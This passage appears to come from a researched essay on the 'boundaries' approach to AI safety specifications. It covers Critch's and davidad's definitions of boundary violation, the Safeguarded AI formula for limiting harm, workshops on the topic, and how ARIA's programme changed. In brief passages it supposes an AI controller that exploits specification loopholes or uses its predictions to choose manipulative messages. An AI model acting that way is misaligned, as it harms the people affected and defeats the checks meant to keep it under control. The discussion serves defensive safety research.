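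*«Boundaries», Part 3a* comes closest to a formal account, in a short discussion. Critch describes an organism's behaviour with a decision rule, which takes the current state of its inside and boundary and gives probabilities for what its inside and active boundary will do next. In his example of two single-celled organisms exchanging DNA, neither violates the other's boundary as long as the other's decision rule keeps working and leads it to open its boundary. Critch speculated that standard protocols of this kind tend to emerge wherever living systems form colonies, and suspected that this could be proved as a theorem.

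It is not obvious how to extend this to surgery, because a patient under general anaesthetic is not making decisions. The protocol would have to let an earlier decision authorise a later crossing. It would also have to exclude consent obtained through manipulation, which brings back the problem of persuasion. Lakin thought that consent resolves the surgery case but warned that in many other cases it does not cancel a violation, and he gave no rule for telling the two kinds of case apart.

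A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* raised another puzzle, about viruses infecting cells. A cell generally lets viruses in through its membrane, much as it lets in nutrients, so the viruses don't have to break through. The commenter could not find a difference between the two cases without referring to what the cell prefers. Davidad's definition may provide one, because a model of a normally functioning cell would predict what the cell does with nutrients, but not that it will start producing viruses. This works only if the modellers exclude infection from the normal behaviour of cells, even though infection is very common.

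### Boundaries that people have to choose

Evan Miyazono of the AI safety organisation Atlas Computing, who read *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, noted that some boundaries depend on a choice and raised cases in which the boundary is a person's own body. If bodily boundaries exist to keep a metabolism going, euthanasia might always be a violation, even when the person asks for it. He also wondered how much of a toxin someone can give another person before it counts as a violation, since people constantly breathe out carbon dioxide near one another and often serve one another alcohol. He could not think of a single convincing rule for this, but said that might be his own limitation. Neither Critch's measure nor davidad's definition includes a threshold, so developers would have to choose one.

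Boundaries also change over a lifetime. A reader of *«Boundaries», Part 3a* asked how the theory should treat a baby, who acquires a boundary gradually, or a dying person who loses agency over several years. One commenter on Lakin's January post argued that groups such as friendships, families and companies also have membranes, because their members act partly as one system. A specification would then need to give each of many overlapping membranes a weight and add them up, with most of the weight going to individual humans. Lakin asked why developers shouldn't write the weights in by hand. The commenter accepted that as a backstop but worried about dogs and about people outside whichever group the developers chose to protect.

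Miyazono guessed that boundaries that emerge without anyone choosing them might be enough for every use that involves preserving life. If so, many of these disputes would not matter to davidad, who needs the rule mainly to prevent catastrophes.

### Harm that leaves the boundary intact

Some harms would fall outside the definition wherever people drew the boundary. A commenter on *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* imagined that Bob wants to hurt Steve, whom he knew before anyone built an AI system to enforce membranes. Bob creates minds that Steve would care about and makes them suffer, but never tells Steve. Steve's actions and experiences don't change, so a model of him predicts as well as before. Bob also needs no information from inside Steve's membrane, because he can rely on his memories.

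One reply is that the created minds may be moral patients. A specification that protected their boundaries would forbid hurting them, whether or not Steve knew about it. But the world-model would have to recognise minds running on a computer as beings with boundaries, and there are other loopholes.

Thomas Cederborg developed this objection in the September 2024 post that Lakin helped fund. He considers a powerful autonomous AI that takes its goals from billions of people and gives everyone the same kind of membrane. A person's membrane cannot cover everything they care about, because other people may care just as much about the same things and want the opposite. For example, if two people disagree about what should happen to a historical monument, it cannot be inside both their membranes. Cederborg proposes giving each person a say in which preferences about them the AI adopts. This avoids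 the contradiction because it doesn't give anyone control over outcomes. He presents this condition as necessary but far from sufficient, so its main use is to reject proposals that clearly fail to meet it.

His argument applies less directly to the OAA, where the planner is not supposed to be trying to hurt Steve. The planner could still harm him through a loophole while pursuing another goal, but it would have no reason to search for the loophole that hurts him most.

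A different commenter on Lakin's post doubted that any reasonably precise definition could both be useful and come close to guaranteeing safety. The commenter suspected that, for any given definition, it would be easy to describe ways of torturing or destroying someone without piercing their membrane, or to show that people could not all have such membranes at once. Someone could close the loopholes by claiming an entire US state as their membrane, and would be safe as long as nobody pierced it. But other people would have to pierce it all the time, and many such membranes would overlap. The framework would then amount to a theory of implied consent, and the membranes would add nothing to it.

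Another participant replied that this claim covered all possible membranes but had no step-by-step argument for it. The discussion also produced a narrower conjecture, which nobody in the thread proved either, that most rules mentioning only the membrane and not what is inside it will either let attackers do damage or restrict the person so tightly that the rule itself harms them.

Davidad's own verdicts support half of the charge, since destroying someone's food can kill them without piercing anything. But he and Lakin meant the definition to work alongside other rules, such as a requirement to provide food.

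## Fitting the definition into a formally verified system

Davidad got the chance to build part of his plan as director of Safeguarded AI, a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government funding body. At the end of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, Lakin told readers to consider the exchange in the context of the OAA, for which davidad had about £50 million of government money over three years. The programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), first appeared the same month. It contains an example of a complete safety specification, so readers can check where a rule about boundaries would go.

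### The example specification

The example limits the probability that an AI controller harms somebody who would have been fine if the AI had done nothing:

Eω∼Ω( ∃v:V Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v)(WorldModel(S ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

Ω covers everything the world-model leaves uncertain, such as the weather or how a particular person will react, and ω is one way it could all turn out. The world-model has an open slot, S, for whatever is in control. With ω fixed, putting AIController in the slot gives one course of events, and putting DoNothing there gives what would have happened without the AI's actions. V is presumably the set of people the specification protects, and ∃v:V means that the rest of the statement is true of at least one of them. The symbols ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not". E averages over Ω, counting 1 when the statement is true and 0 when it is false,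 so the result is the probability that the statement is true, which has to stay below one in 10,000.

Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that only one person is at risk and that there are 100,000 equally likely ways for the uncertainties to turn out:

| Harmed with the AI in control | Harmed if the AI does nothing | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 6 |
| Yes | Yes | 500 |
| No | Yes | 2,000 |
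| No | No | 97,494 |

Only the first row counts. The probability is 6 in 100,000, so the controller passes. With ten cases in that row, it would fail no matter how many times it saved the person in the third row. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis also rules out such trade-offs.

The formula also doesn't account for the number of victims. A controller with a one in 20,000 chance of killing everyone would pass as easily as one with the same chance of killing a single person. A specification meant to prevent extinction would need a much lower limit for harm on that scale. Davidad offered the formula only as an illustration, and developers could add such a limit as a second condition.

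### What could count as harm

Davidad left "Harmed" undefined. Developers would have to define it in the same language as the world-model, and a boundary violation is an obvious candidate. This is an inference from what he was telling Lakin at the time, because neither the thesis nor a later revision mentions Markov blankets or boundaries in Critch's sense. In the revision, Davidad referred readers to work on quantifying harm by Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern.

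Another candidate is the formal definition of harm, based on causal models, that Richens, Beard and Thompson proposed in *Counterfactual harm* (2022). They showed that any definition based only on what actually happened conflicts with basic intuitions in some situations. Davidad's formula already compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so "Harmed" itself could be a simple description of someone's condition, such as being injured.

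His definition of piercing, which compares the prediction errors of two models of a person, would fit into the formula fairly well. Developers can measure a model's prediction error on a single course of events, and the comparison with DoNothing would show whether the AI's action caused the error. Critch's measure of infiltration fits less well because it describes a probability distribution over histories, whereas the formula concerns whether someone came to harm in a single history. Developers would have to limit infiltration in a separate condition or invent a version that scores each history.

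The choice of definition would also change which plans pass. If "Harmed" includes starvation, the formula rejects a plan in which an AI system makes people dependent on its machines and then lets them starve within the modelled period, because they would not have starved if it had done nothing. The same plan passes if "Harmed" means only a pierced boundary. "Harmed" could therefore be defined as a boundary violation or any of several other conditions.

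### Finding boundaries in data

The formula assumes V is given. Before a checker can test whether anyone was harmed, the world-model has to contain people and, if harm means a boundary violation, their boundaries. The thesis doesn't supply a list of the kinds of things in the world. Davidad wanted the programme to build a "meta-ontology", a framework in which people and AI systems could later write such lists for particular uses.

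Lakin tentatively suggested in September 2023 that an AI system could find the boundaries by causal discovery, working out from data which variables influence which others. He had asked a member of the Causal Incentives group, which studies how to identify agents in causal models, whether the method could find agents in the real world. He remembered the answer as something like "yeah possibly", though doing so didn't seem to be the group's goal.

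A method that found every Markov blanket would still not pick out the people, because many other things have Markov blankets too. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* gives the example of a rock, which has reasonably clear boundaries that usually last much longer than those of living things. A blanket is also primarily a feature of a model, so a model with different variables will have different blankets. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Jelle Bruineberg and colleagues criticise a literature in neuroscience and philosophy for confusing the concept's use as a tool for statistical inference with its use as a claim about where an agent physically ends and its environment begins.

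Davidad's own plan depends less on automatic discovery, because he expected people to help build the world-model, and these modellers could also label the people in it. Labelling by hand is practical for a hospital or a power grid, but much harder for a model of the whole world that has to work for decades, because most of the people who need protection may not have been born when the modellers finish.

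### Agents that move

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, doubted that Markov blankets could follow anything that moves. Lakin wrote up this objection as an imaginary conversation, *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, and Demski commented on the draft.

Suppose each variable in a model describes a small region of space at one moment. A grasshopper sits in one region and will hop either left or right, depending on what it senses. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables, defined before anyone learns their values, so the modeller has to decide which regions count as inside without knowing which way the grasshopper will hop. If the inside includes both landing places, it will contain some empty air, and if it includes neither, it will lose the grasshopper when it jumps.

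On 20 November 2023 Demski published the argument as *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, crediting it to Sam Eisenstat. He considered getting around the problem by building a model with a variable for the agent at each moment, wherever it is. But a modeller who can do this has already found the agent and doesn't need a Markov blanket to locate it.

John Wentworth replied that Demski's notion of a blanket was too narrow. A blanket can be any quantity that, once known, makes the inside statistically independent of the outside. It does not have to be a set of variables that cuts the original network in two. For example, the temperature and lighting at the surface of the skin are well-defined quantities wherever the skin is. Demski accepted this and marked his post "no longer endorsed", and Lakin removed the criticism from his own post.

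Wentworth and Demski then nearly swapped positions. Wentworth thought that part of the argument still held, since anyone who knows which quantities form the blanket presumably already knows where the agent is. Demski disagreed, because knowing that skin temperature and lighting together form a blanket doesn't tell anyone where the skin is. But he thought the reply had a drawback, since Critch needs boundaries with inputs and outputs, which are causal notions, and a quantity defined only by statistical independence may not have inputs or outputs. Eisenstat was "somewhat satisfied" but saw further questions of this kind.

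One reader suggested recovering causation through abstraction. The modeller would define a simpler, high-level model and map the detailed physical model to it so that every intervention in the physical model corresponds to an intervention in the simpler one. Davidad's definition of piercing, given two months later, also starts from an abstract causal model, so the grasshopper is much less of a problem for him than for someone who hopes to derive boundaries from the physics.

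The remaining difficulty is how to find the abstract model. Another commenter told Lakin that good models of a grasshopper use properties such as its hunger and its distance from food, which keep their meaning when the grasshopper jumps. Lakin asked how an AI system would locate those properties. This is again the problem of finding V, which withdrawing the criticism did not solve.

### Time

Critch's measure compares the world at one clock tick with the world at the next, so its results depend on how long a tick lasts. Suppose the clock ticks once a second and a light flashes outside someone's window. At the first tick, their eyes haven't yet registered the flash. By the next, it has passed through their eyes and changed their brain. The measure counts this as direct influence on the inside, even though the light came in through the eyes as usual. A faster clock removes this error, but it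 also spreads a single attack over more ticks, so averaging over ticks gives a smaller number for the same attack.

Davidad's alternative is a partial order, which records only which events causally precede which. If two people in different cities sneeze at about the same time, the modeller doesn't have to decide who sneezed first. The modeller could then check whether every causal path from an event outside a person to an event inside passes through an event at the boundary, and the length of a tick would no longer matter. But davidad did not write out a definition of infiltration in these terms.

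Garrabrant wanted to go further and define boundaries without relying on time at all. His view of causation draws on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. The order of events seems to be a poor guide to causation in some cases, such as accurate prediction. If an AI system works out on Monday what someone will decide on Tuesday, its answer depends on how that person reasons, even though the answer comes first. Davidad considered Garrabrant's view "clearly even better" than his own and would not have been shocked if it turned out to be essential, but he thought it would make boundaries even harder to define. Lakin wrote that he didn't understand the issue in detail and didn't feel inclined to look into it.

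The ARIA thesis allows any of these choices. Davidad wanted a modelling language that doesn't assume that states are discrete or that dynamics unfold in time. He also wanted it to represent uncertainty for which nobody has a single probability distribution. Critch's measure needs a single distribution, so a model with several would give a different amount of infiltration for each. The specification would probably have to use the largest amount.

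### An observer who can simulate a person

Lakin worries that the concept fails for someone who can simulate another person. Demski describes a precise counterpart to this problem in a footnote to *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*. If a model includes complete information about the state of the world, learning one variable gives no new information about another, so all variables are trivially independent. Any set of variables is then a Markov blanket, including sets unrelated to anyone's skin or senses.

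The OAA partly addresses this by separating the world-model from the system that acts. The checker uses the probabilities in the world-model, not the AI controller's own predictions, so people keep their boundaries in the proof even if the controller can predict them perfectly.

But the controller could still use its predictions to pick whichever sentence produces the response that best serves its objective, which is an extreme form of the persuasion problem. Davidad's suggestion to forbid superhuman systems from sending messages to humans would help, if feasible, because nobody would have to classify the sentence.

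### The two workshops

Many of the people who had raised these problems met at the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop on 10–12 February 2024. In an April update, Lakin listed thirteen participants, including davidad, Critch, Garrabrant, Demski, Duettmann and Miyazono. The Foresight Institute, the Long-Term Future Fund and Blake Borgeson supported the event. Lakin also announced that Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had granted $40,000 for boundaries projects and workshops.

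The Mathematical Boundaries Workshop was in Berkeley that same week. Lakin, Miyazono and Manuel Baltieri had invited people with stronger mathematical backgrounds, many of them category theorists, who study how mathematical structures fit together. The organisers wanted design decisions that would lead to a more concrete model. Few people from the first workshop came back, and davidad could not attend. Miyazono was responsible for much of the moderating but felt that he didn't know enough mathematics for it, and Baltieri and Brendan Fong took over much of the work.

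On the second morning Nathaniel Virgo gave a talk on control theory, and the participants liked it so much that they devoted most of the remaining time to related ideas. The talk covered the good regulator theorem (roughly, anything that controls a system well must act as a model of it). One group then tried to generalise the law of requisite variety, another result from control theory, by which a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it faces.

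Another group went through Virgo's talk slowly and wrote down every key word and symbol. According to Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries* (2024), the participants discovered that each had been translating the talk into a different branch of mathematics. They had come to argue about the meaning of "boundary" and "boundary violation" but instead argued about "system" and "dynamics". The write-up proposes that organisers of any further workshop define such basic terms beforehand.

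It also suggests definitions, taken from the category theorist David Jaz Myers. An interface is a type of connection that a system can have with other things, and every system has one. An interaction is a rule for connecting several interfaces, and applying it to systems with those interfaces produces a larger system. Davidad's thesis cites the same theory as a model for building world-models out of parts, so the proposal would suit his programme. But the group had not yet agreed on how to define time, a state space or a part of a system. Critch's measure needs all three, since it divides the state of the world into parts and compares them at successive times. The group was therefore still some way from defining a boundary violation.

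Miyazono distinguished physical boundaries, such as skin, from ranges that a system has to stay within, such as survivable body temperatures. He thought the ranges might be better called margins. Control theory suits margins well because controllers keep quantities within a range, but Critch had been writing about separations between an inside and an outside.

The problem comes from the programme's plan to combine many scientific models. Developers who specify a violation in one model should be able to identify the same violation in another. In a model of cells, for example, an infection might consist of virus particles entering a cell and taking over its machinery. In a model of an epidemic, an infection is a person moving from the "susceptible" group to the "infected" group, and the model contains no cell or skin to cross. A proof about the epidemic model would not show that anyone's boundary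 was protected unless someone had shown that the two descriptions match. Miyazono liked the problem because it was concrete, but he warned that pursuing it could lead well away from Critch's formulation.

### How the programme changed

Davidad stopped using the name OAA in March 2024, and Safeguarded AI opened for applications soon afterwards. The programme's central idea was the gatekeeper, an AI workflow that lets an autonomous system act only after checking a proof that the system meets its specification. One part of the programme would build the language and the proof checker, another would train AI systems to use them, and a third would test the results in areas such as energy supply and clinical trials.

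ARIA dropped the training work first. In its *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, it had offered one organisation an £18 million grant, with a deadline of 1 October 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, davidad said that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and that he now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop. When he told colleagues that he would probably select nobody, one of them asked why they didn't just stop, and they did.

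Davidad instead wanted to make the mathematical tools useful for a wider range of problems. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for power grids and other critical infrastructure. A firewall is one of Critch's examples of a boundary, but davidad didn't mention boundaries in the interview. Securing a firewall also doesn't require defining a violation of a person.

ARIA then moved the applied work towards cybersecurity as well. ARIA explains on its *Safeguarded AI* page that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Davidad became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, replaced him as director. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects on proving that software and hardware are secure.

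In the second version of the *Safeguarded AI* thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann moved the £18 million to the tools. She also gave up on an early international agreement to use gatekeepers, which she judged had become less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient. She kept the idea of limiting the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing, but did not suggest what should count as harm. The thesis uses the word "boundary" only in connection with organisations and with hardware and software, and does not mention Markov blankets.

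Ammann treats specifications as choices about acceptable risks and trade-offs, which researchers have to elicit from the people affected and then combine. Davidad had also planned for stakeholders to make these choices in the OAA, but he hoped boundaries would give them a short rule that hardly depended on anyone's preferences. Under Ammann's approach, a specification could still include a rule against boundary violations if the stakeholders asked for one. Her possible applications include medical devices and robots that work around people, for which somebody will have to decide what counts as harm to a person.
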